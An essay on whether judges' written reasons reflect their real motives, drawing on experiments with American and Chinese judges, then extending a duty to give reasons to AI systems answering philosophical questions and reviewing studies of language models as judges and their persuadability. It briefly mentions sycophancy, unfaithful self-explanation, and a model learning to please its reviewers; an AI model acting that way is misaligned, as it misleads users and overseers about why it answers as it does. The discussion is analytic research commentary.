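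The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but none mentioned the defendant's character.

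The gap also gives a rough minimum for how many judges were swayed. If 45 more judges in every 100 uphold one man's conviction than the other's, at least 45 in 100 would have ruled differently on the other man. Nobody can say which ones. A judge who upheld Vuković's conviction might have upheld Horvat's too, and her reasons may be a complete account of her thinking. But as a group, the judges left out something that decided many of their rulings.

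One could defend the judges by saying they took Vuković's nationalism as evidence that he wanted the crimes to happen. But even the prosecution accepted that he had not specifically directed his help at those crimes, and a judge who reasoned this way had no motive to hide it.

A weak precedent is also easy to cite for either result. A judge who wants to uphold the conviction can dismiss the first precedent as a remark in passing, or say that the second settles the matter. Either way she discusses the precedent, which may be why the judges wrote so much about precedent even though it didn't visibly affect their results.

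### How large is the effect?

The 45-point gap is probably an overestimate. With so few judges, only a large difference can reach statistical significance, so significant effects found in small samples tend to be larger than the true ones. When Spamann and colleagues pooled 299 judges from seven countries, including most of the original Americans, the gap between the two defendants shrank to 9 points and was only borderline significant. The effect of precedent was even smaller, at 5 or 6 points, and not significant.

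In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy for a party mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports a strong sympathy effect among 31 federal judges and none among 91 students at elite law schools, who followed the law instead. The judges may be the same ones studied in 2016, so this is not clearly a second finding of bias.

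These results don't settle how often a defendant's character sways American judges. They are more consistent about precedent, which judges cite often but which had little effect on their decisions in these experiments. In the seven-country study, even among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, decisions differed by only 10 or 11 points depending on which precedent they were given, and that difference was also not significant. A moderate effect is still possible, because most judges upheld the conviction whatever they read, which left little room for an effect to appear.

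The reasons in these experiments were also short. The Americans averaged 94 words and wrote anonymously. A full opinion would contain more of the judge's legal argument, but signing her name probably would not make a judge more willing to admit that she disliked the defendant.

### Precedents that Chinese judges used and did not cite

In one experiment, Chinese judges left a respectable influence, precedent, out of their written reasons. The Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, except for a small set of official "Guiding Cases". In surveys, most Chinese judges say that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their decisions. To test this, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), in *Precedents and Chinese Judges*, gave the general's case to judges from Zhejiang province. The figures here come from the working paper, *Precedent and Chinese Judges*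 (2019), which covers 48 judges.

The researchers added a third, much stronger precedent. It was the tribunal's real decision to acquit Perišić, with the names changed, so its facts matched those of the case before the judges. Of the judges given a weak precedent, 86% upheld the conviction when the precedent went against the general and 82% when it favoured him. Of those given the strong one, 40% upheld the conviction.

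Only 14 of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent. Eight said they followed it and six said they would not. Leaving out those 14 hardly changes the result, so the precedent seems to have influenced judges who never mentioned it. The computer also recorded what the judges read. They spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on the statute, and about two thirds opened the precedent first.

Only ten judges had the strong precedent, so a few different votes would have changed the result. If we exclude seven judges whose reasons ignored the law or the agreed facts, the share upholding the conviction under the strong precedent rises to 50%, and the overall difference between precedents is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

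The American judges never saw the strong precedent, and the weak ones made no real difference in China either, so the results don't show that precedent moves Chinese judges but not American ones. The judges did differ clearly in what they wrote. Liu and colleagues note that the Americans generally referred to the precedent and often claimed to follow it. In both countries, judges gave the kinds of reasons that an opinion there normally contains. A reader who took those reasons as a record of how the judges decided would have overestimated the influence of precedent on the American judges and underestimated it on the Chinese judges.

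### How a bias becomes a legal reason

Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how judges write opinions for decisions swayed by something they are not allowed to mention. In experiments with serving Chinese judges, they first confirmed that facts outside the law influenced decisions. They then identified the legal techniques that judges may use to justify the result. Judges interpret legal standards and concepts to fit it, adjust whether a law applies, find or deny causation or foreseeability, and draw different conclusions from the same facts.

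Liu and colleagues printed the judges' reasons in the general's case, and these include an example of each technique. The examples below all come from judges who had the same file, with Horvat as the defendant and the weak precedent against him. They do not show that any of these judges was biased.

One judge conceded that Horvat had not directed his help at any particular crime, but concluded that "specific direction" could be extended to cover help directed, as his was, at a particular army. Judges disagreed about whether the law applied. One acquitted Horvat, reasoning that he had been carrying out a government decision and doing his duty. Another upheld the conviction, relying on the part of the tribunal's statute under which no official position excuses anyone.

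Two judges disagreed about foreseeability and causation. The first thought a senior officer should have anticipated what the army would do with his support. The second thought a logistics officer was not responsible for how the troops at the front used the supplies, because that was their decision. On the facts, one judge inferred from Horvat's failure to act during three years of shelling that he had acquiesced in the crimes, while the judge who stressed Horvat's official duty found the evidence insufficient.

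These sentences are ordinary steps in legal reasoning that an unbiased judge could have written, so a reader cannot tell which are rationalizations for a conclusion reached on other grounds. Comparing groups of judges can reveal the bias. If judges who know something discreditable about a defendant find the harm foreseeable more often than judges who do not, their finding on foreseeability has shifted along with their verdict. An appeal court has only one opinion, so it cannot make this comparison. It also tends to defer to the trial judge on the facts, so a bias that works through factual conclusions is the most likely to survive an appeal.

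### What a reason is worth if it was not the real one

Liu and Li conclude that their findings cast doubt on whether reasoned opinions guarantee that judges are transparent and trustworthy. The findings clearly undermine the claim about transparency, but a stated reason can be useful even if it played no part in the decision.

A published reason can bind a judge later even if she didn't believe it, because the commitment Schauer described comes from publishing it. If she convicts Vuković because she dislikes him, but writes that any substantial help to an army that commits war crimes is enough for a conviction, her stated reason also applies to Horvat, even if she would like to acquit him. The experiments could not test this, because each judge decided only one appeal.

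Other people can also check a judge's stated reason without knowing the judge's motive. One Chinese judge wrote that the general had specifically directed his help at the crimes, although both sides had agreed that he had not. Anyone who reads the case file can catch that error, whether it came from haste or from a wish to convict.

The stated reason may also be sound. The tribunal's appeal judges disagreed about whether help must be specifically directed at the crimes. One panel acquitted Perišić in 2013 because his help had not been, and in January 2014 another panel rejected that reasoning in a discussion of more than twenty pages. A judge who convicts Vuković because she dislikes him can adopt the second panel's argument, and her motive doesn't make that argument weaker.

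Readers cannot learn from an insincere reason what went wrong in the judge's thinking. A court administrator who read the 32 American opinions in order to improve decisions would find judges disputing what the precedent means, and might ask the appeal court to clarify it. The experiment suggests that this would change little. Removing any mention of the defendant's political career from the appeal file might change a great deal, but she would find nothing in the opinions to make her think of it. Vuković's lawyer would be misled in the same way and would argue about the precedent in the next appeal. The same problem arises when a language model explains its own answer.

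This limits what a duty to give reasons can achieve, but the duty can still be useful. Writing reasons before deciding seems to have reduced bias among Liu's judges, and it could do so even if their reasons never mentioned the bias that remained. The American judges, however, knew from the start that they would have to give reasons, and the defendant's character still influenced them.

### How candid must a judge be?

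Most lawyers say judges owe the public candour, but they disagree about how much. Fallon once thought that US Supreme Court justices who concealed the moral or political views behind their decisions had failed in their duty. He changed his mind after distinguishing the obligation of candour from an ideal of candour that even very good judges often fail to meet.

To meet the obligation, judges must offer only arguments they believe are valid and must not deliberately mislead their readers. They must also try to help readers understand how they could consider their reasons legally adequate. A judge who does this has normally met the obligation, even if she omits part of the thinking that determined the outcome. The ideal is much more demanding. It includes disclosing the moral and policy judgments that motivated the decision, giving informative reasons, and thoroughly examining the legal and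 factual arguments before settling on any of them.

Fallon imagines a judge who writes only that the plaintiff wins because the precedent *Marbury v. Madison* requires it, although informed readers would dispute that the case is relevant. If she believes what she wrote, she has not lied, but she has said nothing about how hard the question was or how strong the other side's argument was. Fallon thinks she falls far short of the ideal but normally does not breach the obligation.

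By this standard, an American judge who disliked Vuković without realising it, and believed everything she wrote about the law, is not to blame. A judge who wrote that she was following precedent, but knew it had not affected her decision, is harder to excuse. The two might have written identical opinions. Fallon's obligation depends on what a judge believes, so it is better for deciding whether to blame her than for deciding whether readers can rely on her account.

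In his classic 1987 defence of judicial candour, David Shapiro asked who would be "Grinch-like enough" to argue against it. Fallon, surveying the debate, names several scholars who argue for less than full candour. Michael Wells holds that judges should sometimes put public acceptance of a decision ahead of complete openness. Nicholas Zeppos argues that a strict duty of candour would prevent courts from doing important parts of statutory interpretation. Scott Altman defends judges who avoid looking too closely at their own motives, though he does not defend deception.

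Wells's position has some force because courts depend on people obeying rulings they dislike. If every opinion in a close case admitted that the law ran out and the judge's values decided the case, losing parties might see little reason to accept the result. But people who accept a ruling because the opinion leaves this out are misled about how judges decide, and they may trust courts less when they learn the truth. Altman's position also has some merit, since a judge who believes that the law binds her may try harder to find out what it requires. But if she is sure that her feelings play no part, she has no reason to guard against them.

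Liu and colleagues consider a practical version of this dispute when they ask whether China should let judges acknowledge precedent openly, and they hesitate to recommend it. Openness would help, they argue, because litigants and appeal courts now have to guess which rule a court is really applying. The secrecy also favours people who can afford specialised lawyers, because it takes experience to recognise patterns that no judge will cite. But they also point out that France's legal system has thrived without open discussion of precedent in its opinions. Chinese judges who started citing cases might appear to be taking power from other institutions, and writing in an unfamiliar style would slow down already overloaded courts.

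Openness is easier to ask for in the Chinese case than in the American one. Chinese judges know that they read precedents and have no reason to be ashamed of it, so they could cite the ones they use if the rules allowed it. But no rule can get an American judge to disclose a dislike she has not noticed, and if she has noticed it, disclosing it would give the losing side a ground of appeal. In her case, the searching inquiry in Fallon's ideal is more useful than disclosure. Even if she does not know what moved her, she can ask before signing an opinion against Vuković whether the same argument would have satisfied her if the defendant had been Horvat. The participants in the death penalty experiment had to do something similar when they imagined that a study had come out the other way.

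## What would the same duty require of an AI system making a philosophical claim?

Must a person give a kidney to a stranger who will die without it, if nobody else is a match? Most healthy people can live normally with one kidney, but giving one up means an operation, several weeks of recovery and a very small risk of death. A language model will answer this question, usually with some reasons. Under a duty like the one courts have, its answer would also have to reply to the best argument against it and fit what people have already concluded about similar cases.

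### Questions with no answer key

Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will have to do philosophy even if nobody asks them philosophical questions. He says that philosophers often work out how a concept applies to unusual cases. For example, they might define knowledge as justified true belief, then test the definition on someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Her belief is justified and true, but most people would deny that she knows the time, so the definition fails.

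AI systems will have to extend concepts in the same way when they meet situations unlike those in their training. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation, which clearly includes brainwashing but less clearly includes emotional rhetoric. A very capable system could predict how a person would react to each possible wording, which no teacher or advertiser can do. It could not always ask people what counts as manipulation, because they might not understand the situation, and its wording of the question might determine their answer.

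Carlsmith wants systems to extend concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection. He calls this "human-like" philosophy, since there may be no objectively correct way to extend a moral concept. He expects advanced systems to become capable of it and worries more about whether they will do it.

An AI system's philosophical claim is also hard to check. Researchers can grade a forecast once its date has passed, but no later event shows whether a person is obliged to give up a kidney. They can record that opinion has shifted or settled, but that doesn't show the opinion is right. If the aim is an answer people would endorse on reflection, they need to see the reasons for it, and a duty to give reasons would require the system to state them.

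The duty should not apply to every remark. Carlsmith points out that people often get philosophical questions, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, wrong without much consequence. *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW about officials who use generative AI, makes a similar allowance for simple or low-stakes decisions, such as a ticket for a driver filmed passing a red light. A patient's sister deciding whether to donate deserves a fuller answer than someone making conversation.

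### Explanation and justification

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI, argues in *Explanation and justification* that current work on explainable AI does not give people what they need. She wants "justifiable AI", which can show that its decisions are acceptable under a society's rules and norms. Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan. An explanation might show that her postcode lowered her score. A justification would have to show that a bank may refuse people loans because of their postcodes, and perhaps nobody can show that.

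Lawyers have debated whether the European Union's data protection law gives individuals a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Gillis and Simons argue that the debate should start with who is justifying what to whom, because the answer determines what kind of explanation is useful.

A model might answer the kidney question as it does because most of the texts in its training data treat donation as optional, or because the user's wording made a reassuring answer more likely. Either explanation could be true without giving anyone a reason to keep or donate a kidney. The duty in this section is to justify the answer. Whether the stated reasons also describe what produced it is a separate problem, as it was for judges.

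### What alignment researchers have taken from courts

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey ways of using law to make AI systems behave as people want. They argue that giving reasons makes legal decisions legitimate, by allowing oversight and respecting the people affected as rational, and partly makes up for the public's inability to watch officials while they decide. They suggest that institutions could require AI systems to justify high-stakes decisions and actions that might violate legal rights.

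In one of their examples, a user asks a system to unmask anonymous social media accounts using public information, and the system's only instruction is "respect privacy". A system using legal methods would consider similar earlier cases and the purpose of the instruction, and regulators could require it to justify its interpretation.

Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with law as a lower bound, because law doesn't address many moral questions. That bound is low in the kidney case. The law doesn't force people to give up kidneys, and in England a passer-by with no connection to a drowning child has no legal duty to save her. Refusing to donate is therefore easy to justify legally, but that doesn't settle whether it is morally acceptable. An AI system can use the courts' method here, but it needs to apply norms other than legal ones.

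Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) looks more closely at precedent. He compares AI models to judges, who extend a pattern of earlier decisions to a new case and then give reasons that inform later decisions. He also pairs two theories of legal reasoning with two ways of training models. His account dates mostly from 2024.

The first pair is Dworkin's theory, in which general moral principles guide the reading of past cases, and Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. A model trained to follow a written list of principles picks the better of two answers, and training then moves the main model towards answers of that kind. In one experiment the researchers used a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, and it worked fairly well. But they noted that the model has to infer what the phrase means, presumably from its training data. The principles influence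 the answers, but this training does not by itself require the model to state which principle an answer relies on.

The second pair is legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy and a method based on decided cases. Researchers at the University of Washington took questions from an online legal-advice forum and asked experts which facts would change their view of a good reply. A language model then wrote variants of each question, changing one such fact at a time, such as the user's age. Members of the public judged possible replies to the variants. When Caputo wrote, nobody had trained a language model on such a collection of judged cases. He proposes that the people who judge the cases also write down their reasons, so that a model can learn from them.

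An older method does make a system cite its rules. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that follows rules written in a formal logic as closely as it can. When a user asks why it did something, the program compares what the agent did with what it could have done and reports which rules the alternative would have broken. A delivery robot built this way could say that it arrived late because the quicker route crossed a lawn it had to avoid. This works when someone has already written the rules down, but people argue about the kidney because they disagree about what the rule is.

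### The pond and the violinist

Two famous verdicts could serve as precedents for the kidney question. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer imagined a person walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. She can save the child by wading in and getting her clothes muddy, and nearly everyone agrees that she must.

A year earlier Judith Jarvis Thomson had imagined music lovers kidnapping a woman and connecting her kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die unless he stays connected for nine months. Thomson expected readers to agree that the woman may disconnect herself. She used the case to argue that abortion can be permissible even if a fetus is a person.

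| Case | Counts for a duty to help | Counts against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowning child | A life is at stake | Muddy clothes | Must help |
| Violinist | A life is at stake | Another person uses her organs; it takes nine months | Need not help |
| Kidney | A life is at stake | Another person uses her organ; surgery; she loses the organ for good | ? |

These verdicts differ from a court's holdings because they come without an agreed reason. Thomson argued for hers, but a reader can share her verdict without accepting her argument. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and thinks it helps people with different values live under the same law. An AI system trying to follow the violinist verdict therefore has the same difficulty as a lower court with an unexplained order, and has to say what it takes the verdict to rest on.

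Suppose the verdict in the violinist's case rested on bodily use alone, so that nobody has to let another person live off her organs. In Horty's terms, bodily use then ranks above saving a life. The kidney case also involves the use of an organ to save a life, so there is no duty to donate if the two cases are decided consistently. It makes no difference that a donor recovers within weeks, because on this reading the verdict did not depend on the use lasting nine months. Someone who disagrees must either name a fact in favour of donating that was missing from the violinist's case or give up the verdict.

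If the verdict rested on bodily use and the nine months together, only the combination would rank above a life, and a kidney donor is not confined to bed for nine months. The pond case doesn't show that the donor must give a kidney, because the rescuer there only gets her clothes dirty. The system therefore needs a further reason whichever answer it gives. It might argue, for instance, that losing an organ permanently is at least as bad as nine months in bed.

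Changing one fact at a time, as the Washington researchers did, is a good way to choose between these readings. Thomson did this herself when she wrote that refusing would be indecent if the violinist needed the woman's kidneys for only an hour, although he would still have no right to them. So if "must" means that refusing would be wrong, bodily use alone cannot explain the verdict, and the kidney case is open. If it means that the stranger has a right to the kidney, bodily use alone may well explain the verdict, and he has no such right. If an AI system doesn't state which meaning it is using, it can switch between the two without anyone noticing.

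The factors also need definitions. If "bodily use" covered any use of one's body, it would include the rescuer's use of her arms and legs at the pond. A life would then outweigh bodily use in the pond case, but the reverse would be true in the violinist case. The term has to mean something like another person drawing on one's organs. A judge who tries to define "control" of a staircase may find a similar problem.

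### What else counts as precedent

Accepted counterexamples can also serve as precedent. The principle that people must always do whatever saves the most lives would answer the kidney question at once. But it also seems to imply that a surgeon should kill one healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients, which almost everybody rejects. An AI system that relies on the principle has to address the surgeon case, just as a court has to address a precedent the losing side cited.

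The system should also take its own earlier answers into account. If it told one user that she need not give bone marrow to a stranger and now tells another that he must give a kidney, it should name a difference between the cases or withdraw one of the answers. Its developer would have to store past answers and let the system search them, because a language model does not normally see what it has told other people. These answers should carry less weight than considered verdicts, because they show only what the system once said and following them strictly would preserve its mistakes.

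Someone also has to choose whose verdicts count. Anthropic once gathered principles from about a thousand members of the public and reduced them to 75. Caputo objects that the process was majoritarian and left out the principles of people who disagreed. He makes a similar complaint about letting experts decide which facts matter in the case collections. An AI system can partly remedy this by saying when a sizeable group rejects a verdict its answer relies on. Someone who believes that a life always comes before bodily comfort can then see where the argument stops applying to her.

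### Who argues the other side, and who reviews?

In court, the losing party has usually had a lawyer with a strong incentive to find the best argument against the result. When a user asks an AI system about kidneys, no one has such a lawyer. The system could write the opposing case itself, but it might pick an objection that is easy to answer. The user could object, but she may already share the system's view. If the system can tell what she thinks, it may drift towards her view. Kolt and colleagues list this tendency, known as sycophancy, among the persistent faults of current models. People do much the same when they must justify themselves to an audience whose opinion they know.

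To follow a trial more closely, two other models or two people would argue before the system answers, one for the patient and one for the possible donor. The experiments on judges and jurors suggest that the order matters, since writing reasons after a decision had much less effect than writing them before. After reaching a conclusion, the system would owe a specific reply to any argument from the losing side that would defeat the conclusion if it were sound. The Strasbourg court applied roughly this test to Ruiz Torija's time-limit argument.

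The reviewer has a harder job than an appeal court, because the Supreme Court of Canada could settle what the statute meant in Mason's case, and nobody can settle the kidney question that way. But a reviewer can start from the stated reasons, as Canadian courts do when they review officials' decisions. She can check whether the answer describes the earlier verdicts accurately, whether it addresses the central objection, and whether its reason gives an acceptable result in other cases. Carlsmith thinks people can often judge philosophical reasoning that they could not have produced. He recommends using the best human judges first, and later giving them AI help.

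In practice, a second model might review most answers, and philosophers might review a sample. The review also needs to have consequences. Liu's judges were unaffected when told that law students would discuss their decisions, and an appeal court's power comes from being able to set a judgment aside. A developer could withhold each answer until it passed review, and could also train the system on the reviewers' judgments, though the system might then learn to please the reviewers.

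### An answer that complies

An answer to the kidney question that met the duty might read like this:

> Giving a kidney to a stranger is admirable, but refusing is not wrong, because nobody has to lose part of her body permanently to save a stranger. This reason would not excuse someone from giving blood, which the body replaces. The violinist case does not settle the question. Many people think the woman may leave if he needs her kidneys for nine months but should stay if he needs them for an hour, so the verdict seems to rest partly on the length of time, and a kidney donor recovers within weeks. The drowning child does not settle it either, because that rescuer loses only clean clothes. The strongest objection supposes that a sharp stake in the pond is certain to cost the rescuer a kidney. Many people would say that she must still go in. If so, a life outweighs a kidney, and the patient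 in hospital has as good a claim as the child. On the view defended here, she may stay on the bank, which is hard to accept. But people who blame her may be picturing someone who hesitates over a small risk. A person who stays out because she knows she will lose an organ has failed to be heroic, and people are not usually blamed for that. Anyone who would still blame her should reject this answer.

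The reply to the objection is not conclusive, since perhaps people should be heroic when a child is drowning. But a critic can tell which case to argue about. The reply also makes a factual claim about what many people think of the one-hour case, which a survey could check.

A reviewer might instead point out that the stated reason doesn't excuse anyone from donating part of their liver, since the liver grows back, even though that operation is more dangerous than donating a kidney. The system would have to add the danger of surgery to its reason or accept this odd result. Schauer's point about the generality of reasons applies here unchanged.

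A weaker answer could reach the same conclusion by saying that donation is a deeply personal choice, that reasonable people disagree, and that bodily autonomy matters. Each claim is plausible, but none determines whether the woman may disconnect the violinist after an hour, so no verdict about the violinist or the pond could count against the answer.

### When an earlier verdict has to go

Philosophical verdicts such as Thomson's do not bind anyone as precedents do, so the comparison with courts seems to fail. But Singer used the drowning child to argue that people in rich countries must give away far more than they do, and most readers would have to give up a comfortable belief about their own lives to accept that.

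As Carlsmith describes the practice, philosophers give their intuitions about cases real but limited weight. A principle can also earn support by being simple or appealing in itself. When a principle conflicts with an intuition, the philosopher has to revise one of them, and keeps adjusting both until they fit. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Someone who starts out thinking that eating meat is fine may conclude through this process that it is wrong.

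An AI system doing philosophy is like a court that can overrule any precedent, so it has a duty to say which earlier verdict it is giving up, and why. Suppose the system answers that people must donate, on the principle that a person has to save a life whenever she can do so and still live normally afterwards. The woman connected to the violinist could also live normally after nine months, so by this principle she must stay connected. The system cannot keep both the principle and Thomson's verdict that she may disconnect herself.

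The system could openly give up Thomson's verdict that the woman may disconnect herself from the violinist. It might argue that readers are angry about the kidnapping, and that this anger should be directed at the music lovers, not the dying man. It would then have to test this by asking whether readers would still let her disconnect herself if she had been connected by accident. It should also mention that Thomson's argument about abortion loses its main example. A system without the duty to give reasons could defend the principle to one user and Thomson's verdict to another, and neither user would find out about the inconsistency.

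A system can meet any objection based on a case by giving up its verdict on that case, but everyone who still holds the verdict then has a reason to reject the conclusion. There is no agreed scale for how much this counts against the conclusion, just as Dworkin gave none for how many precedents a good principle may leave unexplained. Two careful systems could start from the same verdicts and give up different ones. Carlsmith accepts that philosophers, and people generally, may settle on different ways of fitting their judgments together, and he compares the question of whose philosophy a system should follow to the question of whose values it should serve. The duty to give reasons does not answer either question. But because it requires the system to state its reasons, readers who cannot believe that the woman must stay connected for nine months can see that they should not accept this argument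 for giving up a kidney.

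## Do AI systems answer better when they must give reasons and fit earlier cases?

Katz and Zamir found that people who must write reasons keep closer to the rule. They then gave the same kind of problem, short cases in which the rule and justice could conflict, to three language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions, they compared the models with lay people and with legal professionals, some of them judges. This is the closest test so far of whether a duty to give reasons changes what a model decides.

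Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, although both affect people. The models also did not weigh law against justice as people do. When told to follow the law, they largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the rules. In the earlier example of the tenant who filed a day late because she was in hospital, most human judges would feel some pull both to enforce the deadline and to excuse her. A model told to apply the law would probably enforce the deadline and write reasons that hardly discuss the hospital.

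One explanation is that the models already enforced the deadline against nearly every tenant, so requiring reasons couldn't make them much stricter. Writing reasons could instead have led them to address the unfairness, but apparently it didn't, since the models told to follow the law largely left justice out of both their reasoning and their decisions.

The models did become somewhat less rigid when the instructions told them to consider sympathy for the litigant or to predict what a judge would decide, but they remained far more formalist than people. So telling a model what to think about had more effect than telling it to explain itself. Human judges similarly responded to an instruction to stick to the plain meaning of a text.

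Newer models have replaced all three, and a result about GPT-4o, a 2024 model, may not hold for its successors. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of answers with and without reasons on the newest models, but several studies have tested later models on related questions.

### Models that follow the law

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. GPT-4o responded strongly to the precedent but not to how sympathetic the defendant was. Law students given the same appeal had done likewise, but the judges had not. Posner and Saran then tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

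This looks inconsistent with Katz and Zamir's finding that precedents had little effect on the same model. The most likely explanation is that the cases differed. The appeal depended on one open legal question, and the precedent was the best available authority on it. When a clear rule already settles the outcome, an earlier decision adds little. If that is right, models use precedent when the law is otherwise unclear, and a philosophical question would call for precedent in the same circumstances.

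Posner and Saran's next test used the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to federal judges. A judge sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs a claim for damages. Wyoming's clear rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard, applying the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, so the judge must also consider factors such as where the parties live.

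The human judges did badly by this measure. Klerman and Spamann report that they followed Wyoming's rule about 77% of the time and South Dakota's standard less than half the time, although they had only two states to choose from. Judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to use the old place-of-accident rule instead. The judges also showed some bias towards plaintiffs, and some rulings seemed to avoid a limit on damages.

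When Posner and Saran gave the case to newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested when he described the experiment in an April 2026 lecture that this strength may also be a weakness, because law students apply the law just as rigidly. He asked the audience whether they would want law students as judges.

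In this experiment, the researchers counted an answer as an error if it differed from the result they took the law to require. That works well for Wyoming's rule, but under South Dakota's standard, a judge who gives a different answer may be using the discretion that the standard allows. Klerman and Spamann's study had also been public for some years, so the newer models may have been trained on the case. Both of Posner and Saran's experiments varied the law and how sympathetic the parties were, but not whether the model had to give reasons. They show that models can fit an answer to legal authority very reliably, but not that writing reasons causes this.

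Katz and Zamir also found much less random variation in the models' decisions than in people's. This matters for a duty to fit earlier cases, because a system whose answers vary from day to day will keep contradicting its earlier decisions. But consistent decisions can still be wrong. *AI and the Law*, Katz's account of his own research, describes an experiment on contracts in which one side runs into real hardship. People sometimes waived their rights or even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared it, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

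Models also disagree with one another. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked models for advice on the same cases of efficient breach, where a party would gain by breaking a contract even after paying compensation. One model recommended breach 3.9% of the time and another 100% of the time. Telling models to act as an attorney made some model families recommend breach more often and others less often. On average, models recommended breach about 9 percentage points more often when the contract fixed the compensation in advance.

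A person who asks one of these models about breach a hundred times may therefore get the same answer every time and conclude that the matter is settled. Asking a second model would correct that impression. Likewise, a system could answer the kidney question consistently and still fail to fit the verdicts about the pond and the violinist.

### When does writing first help?

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on what it has already written. Its reasons can therefore influence its verdict only if it writes them first. Liu found that the order mattered for judges too, though a judge who writes her reasons last can still go back and change the verdict.

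Arithmetic shows why writing out the steps before answering can help. To multiply 47 by 36, a person works out that 47 times 30 is 1,410 and 47 times 6 is 282, then adds them to get 1,692. A model that must answer at once has to produce the first digit before it has written down either part. If it writes out the parts first, it can refer back to them when it adds, as a person does with scrap paper.

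In 2024 Zayne Sprague and colleagues studied how general this benefit was by pooling the results of more than a hundred papers and running their own tests on fourteen models. Writing out the steps helped a good deal with mathematics and symbolic logic and very little with most other questions. On an exam covering many subjects, nearly all of the gain came from questions or answers that contained an equals sign.

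The same year, Ryan Liu and colleagues gave models some tasks that people do worse on when they think in words. One was recognising faces, the task behind the verbal overshadowing effect that Oldfather relied on. The models did worse on several of these tasks when they reasoned before answering. In the worst comparison, o1-preview, an early model trained to reason, scored 36 percentage points below GPT-4o answering directly.

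Those studies mostly describe models that wrote out steps because a user asked them to. Leading models now write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text before the answer, by default or whenever the task seems hard. Developers produce this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This has greatly improved results in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

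Asking a model for its reasoning adds little if it already reasons by default. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues found in 2025 that telling such models to think step by step brought small gains at best on graduate-level science questions and made them slower. This limits how much a duty to give reasons could improve a current model's accuracy.

The old pattern probably survives in a changed form. Written reasoning helps most when a problem divides into steps and a mistake in one step shows up later. Choice of law is such a problem, since a model can identify the state, find its rule and apply it to the facts. For part of the kidney question, a model can likewise check in a few steps whether a proposed principle contradicts the verdict about the violinist. But no series of steps shows how much weight that verdict deserves, and training on checkable answers gives a model no direct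 practice in judging this.

### How far can a good advocate move a model?

A judge must be open to persuasion, but not so open that the better lawyer always wins. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how easily models are persuaded. They chose fifteen appeals in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They took the dissents as evidence that competent lawyers could reach either result.

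Four models acted as advocates, writing 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, for both sides of every case. Twenty set-ups acted as judges, using large and small models with more or less reasoning. Three of the four advocate models also served as judges. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, written by different advocates. It then had to think step by step and name the winner. There were about 24,000 trials in all.

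The design gets round the lack of right answers by assigning advocates to sides at random. If the judge decides purely on the merits, each advocate should win half the time against any other. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from half. For two advocates who meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of those trials, persuadability is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

which runs from 0, when they win equally often, to 0.5, when one of them always wins. An advocate that wins 75 trials out of 100 gives a score of 0.25.

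Every judge was persuadable to some degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, beat the weakest, GPT-4o, between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

A low score may mean that the judge formed its own view of the case, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one and is choosing more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis used two further tests to distinguish these explanations. First, they swapped the order in which the sides appeared. Then they let the judge decide with no arguments and showed it only an argument for the opposite result. In one version of this second test, they didn't mention the judge's first verdict. In the other, they presented the test as a conversation in which the judge had already given that verdict. The table shows four of the twenty judges.

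| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Verdict changes when the sides swap order | Verdict changes after a one-sided argument | Same, with its first verdict in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (more reasoning) | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

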